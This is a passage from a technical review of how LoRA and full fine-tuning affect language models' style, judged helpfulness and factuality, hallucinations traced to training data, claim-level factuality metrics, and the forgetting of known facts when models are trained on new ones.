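Some examples from Ghosh and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning also teaches a good deal of style. They asked three versions of Llama-2-7B, each fully fine-tuned on a different dataset, how to relieve stress from work. The Alpaca version wrote a short paragraph recommending mindfulness and a to-do list. The LIMA version wrote an article with headings and numbered steps, beginning with a test to find the causes of the stress. The Dolly version listed ten brief suggestions, such as going to the gym or on a date. Ghosh and colleagues count all three answers as perfect, and take them as a reason to see instruction tuning as a way of extracting knowledge the model already has. This view is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, applied here to full fine-tuning.

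### What more data adds

If LoRA teaches only style and how to begin a response, a small dataset should be enough. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with 1,000, 52,000 and 326,000 examples. LoRA's token shift barely changed as the dataset grew, and they report no significant effect on GPT-4 Turbo's ratings. Those ratings covered the same five qualities as Lin and colleagues' ratings, on the same five-point scale.

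The stable shift is the more persuasive of the two results. With three passes in batches of 32, training takes about 94 steps on 1,000 examples and about 30,600 on 326,000. If LoRA's shift were small only because training stopped too early, it should have kept growing over the longer runs. It evidently levels off quite soon, at least at this learning rate.

The ratings did change, though. These are the average helpfulness scores for Llama-2 tuned on parts or all of Tulu-V2-Mix:

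| Model size | LoRA, 1,000 examples | LoRA, 326,000 examples | Full fine-tuning, 1,000 examples | Full fine-tuning, 326,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.46 | 3.85 | 2.17 | 3.24 |
| 13 billion | 3.72 | 4.10 | 2.63 | 3.23 |
| 70 billion | 4.21 | 4.36 | 3.09 | 3.76 |

For the smallest of these models, LoRA's score rose to 3.58 with 10,000 examples, 3.64 with 25,000 and 3.78 with 50,000, then stayed almost level before reaching 3.85. Scores for the other four qualities also rose overall. If single ratings vary by about one point, an average over 800 answers has a standard error of roughly 0.035, so a gain of 0.39 is very unlikely to be noise. The gain is still modest for 326 times as much data. Using the 70-billion-weight model instead of the 7-billion-weight one added 0.75 with only 1,000 examples.

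The improvement varied by task in a pattern that partly supports Ghosh and colleagues. Averaged over all five qualities, the 7-billion-weight model's score rose from 2.92 to 3.60 on role-play and from 3.12 to 3.67 on writing, but only from 2.01 to 2.13 on mathematics. More data improved the adapter's answers mainly on tasks where manner matters a lot. In medicine, helpfulness was 4.54 after 1,000 medical examples and 4.53 after 52,000, although scores so close to 5 leave little room for improvement.

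The extra examples improved the model's answers, but the average shift from the base model stayed about the same, so the token measure barely captured what the model learned from them.

Full fine-tuning gained much more from extra data than LoRA did, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that it may add knowledge at larger scales. But LoRA with 1,000 examples scored higher than full fine-tuning with 326,000 at every size of Llama-2. Either adapters are much better suited to this kind of training, or something was wrong with the full fine-tuning runs.

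### Fully tuned models with small shifts

Updating all the weights doesn't seem to cause a large shift in general. The two purely supervised chat models that Lin and colleagues studied, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, both had small shifts (5 to 7% of tokens).

Vicuna is the clearer case. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card*, this version is Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The card cites *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) for the training recipe, which was three passes over the data in batches of 128, at a learning rate of 0.00002. The developers built their training code on Stanford's code for Alpaca, which updates every weight, and their description mentions no adapter. Vicuna is therefore almost certainly a fully fine-tuned version of a base model that Ghosh and colleagues also used, yet few of its tokens shifted.

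Mistral-Instruct is less informative because *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2023) doesn't specify whether fine-tuning updated all the weights or used an adapter. The paper describes the model as a "simple and preliminary demonstration", trained on public instruction datasets without any special tricks.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest comparing LoRA with training with human feedback, since both produce small shifts. But Vicuna's shift was also small, and it was fully fine-tuned without human feedback, so full fine-tuning doesn't always produce a large shift. Vicuna's learning rate was two-fifths of the one Ghosh and colleagues used, and its batches were four times as large, so the training recipe may matter more than the number of weights trained.

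Several of the ratings also suggest that full fine-tuning went badly in this experiment. After full fine-tuning on Alpaca, Mistral-7B scored 1.77 for clarity and 1.09 for engagement, where 1 is the lowest possible score. With LoRA and the same data, it scored 4.88 and 3.58. Full fine-tuning seems more likely to have broken the model than to have made it copy Alpaca too closely, since a model that imitated Alpaca's short, readable responses would still be clear. Full fine-tuning doesn't always do this to Mistral-7B. The chat model in *Zephyr* (2023) was trained from the same base model without LoRA, and its developers expected similar results with LoRA.

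The result for Llama-2-70B is also odd. After full fine-tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples, its answers averaged 2.56 for helpfulness. Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned an older Llama model of similar size on the same examples, starting at one-fifth of the learning rate, and its answers compared fairly well with GPT-4's. The two evaluations used different prompts and judges, but it is hard to believe both models were equally well trained.

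These doubts mostly concern the full fine-tuning half of the experiment. The finding that adapters shift few tokens on general instruction data is better supported, because it recurred across datasets and sizes of Llama-2. The small shift may not be specific to adapters, though, since Vicuna's was also small.

Ghosh and colleagues limit their conclusions to general-purpose instruction data and single-turn answers. They did not test follow-up questions, where Zhao and colleagues found the clearest advantage of training over prompting.

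### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment on a base model from 2025 or 2026. A good replication would choose a separate learning rate for each method and measure both tuned models on the same answers. Several recent studies cover parts of the question.

Zhang and colleagues found a small shift after supervised training, which shows that such shifts are not limited to the models of 2023, but they did not compare it with LoRA. *ADEPT* reports that its selective method shifted 2.18% of tokens, while ordinary training of all the weights on medical text shifted 5.61%. Ghosh and colleagues would predict a difference in this direction, although the selective method is not a low-rank adapter. Even the larger figure is within the range that Lin and colleagues reported for chat models.

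Other evidence confirms that the recipe can matter a great deal, even within the same general method. *Sparse but Critical* compared two recipes for reinforcement learning, SimpleRL and DAPO. Over 98% of token positions had almost no divergence from the base model with SimpleRL, compared with just over 83% with DAPO. According to the paper, DAPO probably has a broader effect because it has no penalty for moving away from the base model and places a looser limit on how much each update can raise a token's probability.

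*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) compares training a whole LoRA adapter with training a deliberately or randomly chosen part of one. The researchers measured how much each model's 25 most probable next tokens differed from the base model's on 100 mathematics problems. Training randomly chosen parts left the model close to the base model. Training deliberately chosen parts moved it further, leaving it closer to the model with the whole adapter than to the base model. How far an adapter moves a model's predictions therefore depends on which of its parameters are trained, not just how many.

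## Measuring whether tuned answers are true

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether tuning made a model's answers less true, which token comparisons can't show. A language model rated the answers, and human experts marked errors and looked for their origin in the training data. Models tuned with adapters got better ratings, and the experts traced most of the errors made after full fine-tuning to particular training examples.

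### Ratings from a model judge

GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to give a factuality score of 5 to an entirely correct answer and 1 to an answer with significant errors. It had neither a reference answer nor a search tool, so it could only check answers against what it had learned in training.

These are the average factuality scores for Llama-2 tuned on parts or all of Tulu-V2-Mix, alongside Meta's own chat models:

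| Model size | LoRA, 1,000 examples | LoRA, 326,000 examples | Full fine-tuning, 1,000 examples | Full fine-tuning, 326,000 examples | Meta's chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.48 | 3.72 | 2.13 | 3.35 | 4.34 |
| 13 billion | 3.76 | 4.05 | 2.57 | 3.33 | 4.48 |
| 70 billion | 4.25 | 4.43 | 3.12 | 3.75 | 4.67 |

As with helpfulness, LoRA with 1,000 examples scored higher than full fine-tuning with 326,000 at every model size. The lead was 0.50 for the largest model and 0.13 for the smallest. Full fine-tuning of the smallest model was still improving with more data, scoring 2.48 with 10,000 examples, 2.59 with 150,000 and 3.35 with 326,000, so a larger dataset might have closed the gap.

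Ghosh and colleagues also report that LoRA with 1,000 general examples beat full fine-tuning on 52,000 medical examples when both models answered medical questions. Their tables don't support this for the 7-billion-weight model, which scored 4.35 for factuality with LoRA and 4.37 with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning was also slightly ahead on the other four qualities. The 70-billion-weight model scored 4.56 with LoRA and 4.21 with full fine-tuning, but all five of its full fine-tuning scores are identical to those of the 13-billion-weight model, which is probably a copying mistake. When both methods used the same medical data, LoRA usually scored higher (4.55 against 4.37 for the 7-billion-weight model with all 52,000 examples).

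Ghosh and colleagues found that Meta's chat models scored higher for factuality than every Llama-2 model of the same size that the team tuned, on both the general and the medical questions. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning from human feedback or to more and better instruction data. Either way, further training can evidently raise judged factuality well above what LoRA achieved here.

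With Lin and colleagues' URIAL prompt, the untuned Llama-2-7B scored 4.16 for factuality, while the best LoRA version scored 3.72. These scores come from two studies that used different judges, but the judges gave Meta's 7-billion-weight chat model similar scores (4.26 and 4.34), so a rough comparison seems fair. The LoRA models apparently did not make full use of the knowledge already in the base model.

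The tables don't include an untuned base model, so it is hard to tell whether a low score reflects lost knowledge. Lin and colleagues' score of 3.14 for Llama-2-7B with a plain template can serve as a rough baseline. By that standard, full fine-tuning on Alpaca's 52,000 examples made the answers much less factual (2.07), and full fine-tuning on all of Tulu-V2-Mix made them slightly more factual (3.35).

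Data quality also made a large difference. Full fine-tuning scored 3.10 on about 9,000 good examples that ChatGPT selected from Alpaca, one point higher than on the whole dataset. The smaller size does not explain the gain, because 10,000 unfiltered examples gave only 2.34. LoRA scored 3.42 on all of Alpaca and 3.34 on the filtered version, so most of its advantage over full fine-tuning disappeared with better data.

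### What a factuality rating responds to

The judge's factuality scores seem to reflect more than truth. After LoRA training on 1,000 Alpaca examples, Llama-2's score rose with size, from 3.30 for 7 billion weights to 3.88 for 70 billion. Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion weights, scored 4.06. A model that small is unlikely to know more facts than one over 50 times its size. Phi-1.5's developers trained it largely on textbook-style text, and the judge gave its answers 4.85 for clarity, against 4.28 for Llama-2-70B. That clarity may have raised its factuality score too, especially since the judge gave all five scores in a single reply. Phi-1.5 may also have kept to simpler claims.

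Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues showed that style can mislead human raters in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained base models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on answers written by ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the resulting models as competitive with ChatGPT. In targeted tests, however, the models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. The raters hadn't noticed that the models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style but not its accuracy.

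A model judge can draw on more knowledge than a typical crowd worker, but it may also miss factual errors. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models could spot errors, such as wrong names, altered numbers and invented details, planted in Wikipedia passages and in answers to factual questions. Half of the texts contained an error, and "uncertain" earned half a point, so guessing would score about 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 84%, and most of the others scored between 50% and 70%. The models did worse at finding the exact error. Web search and extended reasoning each helped somewhat.

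All 14 models are newer than the version of GPT-4 Turbo that Ghosh and colleagues used, although several are small. The test is also hard by design, because a planted error leaves the style of a passage almost unchanged, so a judge can't detect it from fluency. The low scores suggest that many of the models can judge by little other than fluency.

An unreliable judge can still rank two training methods correctly if its mistakes are random, because most of them cancel out over 800 answers. They don't cancel out if the judge gives higher scores to a style that one method produces more often, and the LoRA and fully fine-tuned models may well have differed in style. The judge also gave GPT-4 Turbo's own answers 4.90 for factuality, more than any Llama-2 model received on the general questions. Those answers may have been the best, but a bias toward its own writing style would also raise their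 score.

### Tracing errors to the training data

Ghosh and colleagues avoided crowd workers in their human study because of Gudibande and colleagues' findings. They hired four people with doctorates in science or engineering, who checked each factual phrase against several sources. Two of the paper's authors then reviewed every response "for consistency with expectations". The description of the study does not mention hiding which method produced each answer.

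Ghosh and colleagues use "hallucination" more broadly than usual, for any phrase the experts marked as either false or not useful for the instruction. When asked what causes the northern lights, a Llama-2-7B model fully fine-tuned on Dolly described when and where people can see them. Everything in the answer was true, but it counts as a hallucination because it didn't address the question. The answer closely followed a training example about the best place in Europe to see the lights.

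The experts then looked up the training examples containing a marked phrase and judged whether the model had borrowed it from one of them. For Llama-2-7B with full fine-tuning, they traced 87% of 1,000 randomly chosen phrases to a training example about a similar concept. With LoRA, they traced 13.9% of 500 phrases. The rates were similar for both datasets. With full fine-tuning, they were 89.3% for LIMA and 84.5% for Dolly, and with LoRA, they were 14.2% and 13.6%.

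Some individual cases are convincing evidence that tuned models copy from their training data. When asked for the longest and shortest words in English, a fully fine-tuned model answered "Hooptown U.S.A." and "atom". Hooptown USA is a nickname of Spokane, Washington, and an answer in Dolly explains the nickname and mentions the world's largest basketball tournament. Few other sources could have supplied the phrase. The LoRA model trained on Dolly answered correctly with the 45-letter name of a lung disease and the word "a". In another case, a model asked to write a LinkedIn profile template copied much of a real executive's biography from its training data.

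Other cases are much weaker. One model had to summarize an article about the job market, which reported that wage gains had fallen slightly, and it wrote "Higher wages". Ghosh and colleagues trace this to a training example on the minimum wage, but the model could have misread the article in its prompt.

This search needs a baseline, as the earlier search for shifted words did, because some phrases will match a training example by chance. If the experts had also found a source for 80% of the correct phrases, we could conclude from the 87% that full fine-tuning makes a model reuse its training data, but not that the reuse makes its answers false. Ghosh and colleagues note that the models also borrowed material for accurate answers.

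The matching was apparently loose, too. A simple text search found about 72% of the marked phrases in the training data, compared with the 87% that the experts traced, though the two figures may come from different samples. On average, a keyword from a false response had only a 61.6% chance of appearing in the example that had supposedly caused it.

The low figure for LoRA is the best evidence that the tracing found real matches, not coincidences. The experts searched the same datasets for both kinds of model, so if chance matches were common, they should have found many for LoRA too. This evidence would be stronger if the experts had not known which model they were checking.

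Even if the tracing correctly identifies where errors came from, it doesn't measure how many there were. With LoRA, 86.1% of the errors had no apparent source, compared with 13% under full fine-tuning. If both kinds of model made the same number of untraceable errors, the fully fine-tuned ones made 6.6 times as many errors in total. If both made the same total number, full fine-tuning changed only the mix of errors. Ghosh and colleagues don't report the number of errors per answer, so either is possible.

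In one experiment that comes closer to testing what caused the errors, the experts reworded questions to avoid the concept that seemed to have triggered a false answer. In one case, the model answered correctly when the question asked about being credited with something instead of creating it. This shows that the model still had the fact, which suggests that it had failed to retrieve the fact rather than lost it. But other rewordings failed, and a new wording can change an answer for many reasons. A more direct test would be to delete the suspected example from the training data, retrain the model and see whether the error disappears.

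### Shorter training answers

Models trained on long answers tend to write long answers, and they may run out of accurate information before they finish. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a model fully fine-tuned on LIMA that was asked to list Einstein's major works after 1915. It began with a real paper on general relativity, then extended the list with invented titles such as "On the Quantum Theory of the Zinc Atom".

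To test the effect of length, Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten LIMA's answers, keeping only what was helpful and factual. This cut them to about a fifth of their original length. After full fine-tuning on the shortened set, Llama-2-7B wrote answers less than half as long as before. The four experts compared the two models' answers and sorted each pair into one of five categories:

| Experts' verdict | Share of pairs |
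|---|---|
| Both accurate, and the longer answer more detailed and better | 11.5% |
| Both accurate, but with different content | 16.5% |
| Both completely inaccurate | 21.5% |
| Only the longer answer added false material to extend itself | 32.5% |
| Only the longer answer was wrong about the core facts | 18.0% |

By this count, shorter training answers prevented an error in about half of the pairs. But the study had no category for pairs in which only the shorter answer was wrong, so it could not record errors that shortening introduced. In one such pair, about why Apollo 13 failed, the model trained on the original answers correctly gave an oxygen tank failure as the cause, while the model trained on shortened answers wrote that the spacecraft crashed into the water on landing and left its crew paralyzed.

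The experts also seem to have missed some errors in the longer answers. For example, Ghosh and colleagues present a pair of answers about who created Superman as accurate. The longer answer names the right people, but it dates the first Superman cartoon to August 30, 1941, and describes an animated film from June 1996. The cartoon came out that September, and the 1996 production was a television series. If other long answers contain similar mistakes, the experts' count understates the benefit of shortening.

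In another pair, both models correctly stated that Facebook had become Meta in 2021, a fact that Mistral-7B-Instruct got wrong in Lin and colleagues' example. Full fine-tuning had not erased that fact from Llama-2-7B.

The judge's ratings of this experiment are harder to interpret because Ghosh and colleagues changed the label on one result. A model trained on shortened answers scored 3.16 for factuality. In an earlier version of the paper, they label it as fully fine-tuned, which would mean a gain of 0.84 over training on the original LIMA answers. In the final version, they label it as a LoRA model, which reduces the gain to 0.22. The LoRA label fits the other results better, since this model's five scores average 3.01, while the fully fine-tuned model trained on shortened answers averaged no more than 2.51 on any type of task.

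Those averages by task show little sign that shortening helped full fine-tuning. The average fell from 2.48 to 2.29 on questions that ask for information and rose from 1.25 to 1.39 on mathematics. These averages include ratings for depth and engagement, which short answers tend to lower, so factuality could still have improved.

### Checking one claim at a time

An answer's length affects any measure that scores the answer as a whole. Suppose each claim a model makes has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. An answer with five claims will then be entirely true 59% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 12% of the time, even though each claim is just as likely to be true.

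Researchers can avoid this by counting claims. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) has a model split an answer into short statements that each contain one fact. The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" becomes three statements, about her birthplace, birth year and prizes. A checker then compares each statement with a reliable source, and the score is the share that the source supports.

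This share is a measure of precision, and a model can raise it by writing less. One safe claim per answer would score 100%. Wei and colleagues (2024) therefore added a measure of how much an answer contains. In their method, a model checks each claim by searching the web. If an answer has S supported and N unsupported claims, and a reader wants K true claims, then

- precision P = S / (S + N)
- recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K
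- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if no claim is supported.

Take K = 20 and two invented answers:

| | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 true claims out of 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 21 true claims out of 30 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The shorter answer has higher precision, and the longer one has higher F1@20. The longer answer contains nine false claims, compared with two in the shorter one, and these lower F1@K only through precision. Someone who wants a thorough overview and can check it might prefer the longer answer, but a patient reading about a drug probably wouldn't. The ranking on F1@K also depends on K, the number of true claims the reader wants, and the shorter answer scores higher when K is nine or less. Comparing two training methods therefore requires reporting either precision and the number of claims, or F1@K for several values of K.

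Checking answers claim by claim is slow and expensive because one sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label specific details in models' answers, such as names, dates and citations. A human who checked 50 of these details agreed with Claude on 84%. In a test with planted errors, Claude found 729 of the 904 errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct details.

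A checker with those error rates would make differences between models look smaller than they are. If 80% of one model's claims were true and 70% of another's, the checker would report about 71% and 65%. The order would stay the same, but the gap would shrink from 10 points to 6.5. This is a milder problem than a judge's bias toward certain styles, provided that the checker makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models' answers.

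### Training a model to be more factual

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) used claim-by-claim checking to find out which training texts make a model's answers truer. The researchers trained rank-8 adapters for three models already tuned for chat, using biographies, plot summaries or definitions of medical terms. Some of the training texts came from Wikipedia. The researchers made the others from the model's own answers by splitting them into claims, removing some, and having another model join the rest. If no claims were left, they used a refusal instead.

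They compared several ways of choosing which claims to keep. One was to keep those that Wikipedia supported. Another used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether a claim is true. They also kept claims at random for comparison. The training texts for each subject contained the same number of claims, so differences in length could not explain the results. Mistral-7B-Instruct then wrote biographies of people who did not appear in the training data:

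| Training texts | Supported claims | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Model's own, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own, supported by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own, accepted by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The best adapter raised the share of supported claims from 29.6% to 76.6%. Training could not have taught the model facts about the people in the test, so it must have changed which claims the model made. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, even though the change makes a large difference to users.

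Much of the gain came from shorter answers. Random claims alone, not selected for truth, produced about half of the total improvement, raising the share to 53.4%. For medical definitions, they produced only about a fifth of the improvement, so the effect of length depends on the subject.

Multiplying the averages suggests that a typical biography went from roughly 19 true and 44 false claims to 8 true and 2.5 false. F1@20 would rise from about 0.45 to 0.53 for the answers the model gave, but fall from about 0.44 to 0.37 if every refusal counts as zero. Whether the model became more factual therefore depends on how much a reader values a short answer or an honest refusal.

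*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* used LoRA throughout, and Ghosh and colleagues rated whole answers, so neither study compares LoRA with full fine-tuning claim by claim. Such a comparison would need to include how many claims each model makes and how often it refuses to answer. Without those figures, tuning that only makes a model write less can appear to have improved its factual knowledge.

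The study shows that using an adapter does not guarantee truer answers. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B's chat version on plot summaries from Wikipedia, its share of supported claims fell from 47.4% to 25.8%. Gemma-7B's fell from 28.7% to 21.4%. The adapters had the same rank as Ghosh and colleagues' but a learning rate six times as high, and training on Wikipedia texts ran for ten times as many steps as training on texts the models wrote themselves. These differences may have contributed to the drop. Another possible cause, according to the researchers, is that training on true statements can make a model less factual if the statements are unfamiliar to it.

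## Training on facts the model does not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on unfamiliar facts makes a model less accurate. They first sorted questions by whether the model already knew the answers, then trained it on controlled mixtures of known and unknown facts. They used only full fine-tuning. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer models and included LoRA. The adapters learned about 95% of the new facts, so LoRA can teach a model new facts as well as style.

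### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Both studies use short questions with one correct answer, such as "What is the capital of France?" Before training, the researchers put each question to the base model many times, each time after a different set of worked examples. Kaplan and colleagues used 20 sets of three examples. The answers place each question in one of four categories:

| Category | How the base model answers |
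|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Its most probable answer is correct with every set of examples |
| MaybeKnown | Its most probable answer is correct with some sets |
| WeaklyKnown | Its most probable answer is never correct, but random sampling sometimes gives the right one |
| Unknown | It never gives the right answer |

The researchers then train the model on a mixture of known and unknown facts, and test it on known facts held out of training. The scores are fairly easy to interpret because learning one fact, such as the capital of Peru, does not help the model answer questions about another, such as the capital of Kenya. Accuracy on the unknown facts in the training set measures learning, and a drop in accuracy on the held-out known facts measures damage. The known facts in the training set can teach the model little except how to answer this kind of question.

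Gekhman and colleagues found that the model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones. Its errors on facts it had known before increased roughly linearly as it learned the unknown ones. They concluded that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches them to use it more efficiently, which is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. But their results also show that fine-tuning can add facts if it goes on long enough.

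In these studies, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before tuning. This definition is much narrower than Ghosh and colleagues'. The model may still hold the fact but fail to retrieve it.

### What adapters learned and what they damaged

Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The training set had 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts of four kinds: the country a place is in, the capital of a country, and the language and country of origin of a creative work. They seem to have tested LoRA only on the smallest model, with adapters on all of its modules. These are that model's final scores:

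| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, known facts only | none included | 95.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | about 95% | 81.4% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward weights only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Full fine-tuning with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Adding the unknown facts to the training data for full fine-tuning lowered the score on the held-out facts by 17.8 points. LoRA learned as many new facts as full fine-tuning did, and it reduced that loss by 5.4 points (about 30%) at rank 64 and by 3.4 points at rank 16.

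Rank 16 did slightly worse than rank 64 at preserving old facts, whereas it should have done better if an adapter's small size protected them. That difference could be chance, since about 1,645 development questions were HighlyKnown, and even if the test used all of them, the standard error of a difference between two methods would be about 1.4 points. LoRA's 5.4-point advantage over full fine-tuning is too large to attribute to chance. However, both methods used a learning rate chosen for full fine-tuning, so a different rate might change how much LoRA forgets.

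During the first one or two passes, the model learned how to answer the questions, and its accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. The two larger models followed the same pattern under full fine-tuning, ending at 85–86% on held-out facts, compared with 95–97% after training on known facts alone.

Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less firmly. Under full fine-tuning, the smallest model's accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43%. Even training on known facts alone cut accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 15% to 4 or 5%. Training on easy questions may have made it harder for the model to retrieve facts that it could barely recall before.

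### Training only the attention weights

A transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention weights of the 1.5-billion-weight model, the model learned to answer the questions but acquired only 1% of the new facts and kept nearly all of the old ones. Training only the feed-forward weights gave almost the same result as full fine-tuning.

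They also trained smaller parts of each block. The more new facts the model learned, the more old ones it generally forgot, whichever weights they trained. For example, when they trained only two of the three feed-forward matrices, the model learned 24.2% of the new facts and its held-out accuracy was 88.3%. Freezing weights therefore seems to protect old facts mainly by preventing the model from learning new ones.

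This may not work in larger models. Kaplan and colleagues write that training the whole attention block still causes forgetting in the 7- and 8-billion-weight models, and that preventing it requires training only a single attention matrix. They give no figures for this. In their detailed results for the small model, training the whole block worked at least as well as training any single matrix.

A separate experiment suggests that how much an adapter can memorize depends on which matrices it modifies. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to memorize random sequences of tokens. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an adapter on the feed-forward matrices stored 2.27 bits per trainable number, while one of about the same size on the attention matrices stored 0.53. This may be because an attention adapter influences predictions only indirectly, through what attention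 takes from earlier positions. Hu and colleagues put their GPT-3 adapters only on attention matrices, and results from such adapters may not apply to adapters on every matrix. Kaplan and colleagues did not test an attention-only adapter.

### Why new facts damage old ones

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. The model might run out of capacity, so that new facts displace old ones. Training on questions it can't answer might teach it to always guess. Or new facts might interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations.

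To separate these explanations, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had realistic names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After full fine-tuning on a million of these facts, the model learned all of them in both cases. Its accuracy on held-out facts about real places dropped by 38 points with realistic names, but by only 4 with random identifiers.

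Lack of room can't easily explain this, because the model stored just as many facts in both cases. The researchers also mixed random pieces into the realistic names, to vary how closely the base model's representations of them resembled those of real cities. With 10,000 facts of each kind, forgetting rose steadily with that resemblance:

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
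| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simplified model of memory explains why similarity would matter. Suppose a matrix W stores facts by linking a vector k for each subject to a vector u for its answer. One training step on a new fact changes the matrix by

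ΔW = η(u_new − ū)kᵀ

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. For another subject with vector k′, this step changes the score of any answer y by

η × u_y·(u_new − ū) × k·k′

The last factor measures how much the two subjects' vectors overlap. Bergadena and Milan have similar vectors, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan toward Greece. If the vectors were perpendicular, Milan's scores would not change.

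The formula explains the order of the results but not their size. A similarity of 0.71 is about 1.6 times 0.45, but forgetting was about five times as high. This can happen because the model forgets a fact only when a wrong answer scores higher than the right one, so small changes in the scores often don't change the model's answer.

The formula also suggests why LoRA offered limited protection. Each step's change to W is rank-one, so even a rank-1 adapter can make this kind of change. Limiting the rank therefore doesn't prevent an update from affecting subjects with similar vectors.

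The experiment does not completely rule out guessing. Random identifiers look nothing like place names, so a model could learn to guess when it sees one and still answer normally about real cities. Names with random pieces also look less like real names, so guessing could also explain the graded results.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the damage much more with self-distillation than with LoRA. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned how to answer, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained the model on the full mixture, adding a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the frozen copy's predictions and the current model's. The model learned 93.4% of the new facts and scored 90.8% on the held-out facts, recovering about 72% of the lost accuracy.

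Penalizing changes to the weights was much less effective. One such penalty left held-out accuracy at 80.9%, slightly below LoRA at either rank. In the experiment with invented places, the KL penalty worked about as well when it covered only the 76 tokens to which the frozen copy gave the highest probability, but it did not work when it covered 76 random tokens. The penalty seems to protect old facts by preserving the relative probabilities that the model assigns to plausible answers.

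Self-distillation directly limits how much the model's predictions change during training, yet the model still learned thousands of facts. This is further evidence that a model can learn facts even when its token distribution shifts only slightly.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested their methods on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, but LoRA was not among them. They tracked the 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy on 229 facts that it had known firmly before training:

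| Method | Before training | After 3 passes | After 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 82.1% | 86.9% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| Attention weights only | 81.7% | 85.2% | 86.0% |

Full fine-tuning improved the model's recall for three passes, then reduced it. The final score was about six questions below the starting score, which is weak evidence of lasting harm, although the fall from the peak was larger.

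Ghosh and colleagues also made three passes over Alpaca, and their fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B got very poor factuality ratings. The kind of forgetting Kaplan and colleagues measured probably doesn't explain those ratings, because full fine-tuning had not yet caused any after three passes in their test. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and Ghosh and colleagues used a higher learning rate and larger batches.

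### How many facts an adapter can hold

Even a very small adapter can memorize thousands of facts. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already tuned for chat. After ten passes, the adapters learned essentially all of 500 facts the model did not know, and 98% of 3,000 such facts.

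In the largest test, the model learned 98% of the unknown facts. Adding ten known facts for every unknown one reduced this share to 48%, while adding ten paraphrases of each question raised it to 99%. The test questions included the ones used for training, so these figures measure memorization.

The adapters probably had room for many more facts. Tan and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter on all the linear layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B stored about 2 bits for each of its 1.15 million trainable parameters, or 2.3 million bits. Choosing one answer from 1,000 equally likely ones takes about 10 bits, so the 8,000 new facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment would need roughly 80,000 bits. By this estimate, even a rank-1 adapter could store nearly 30 times as many facts.

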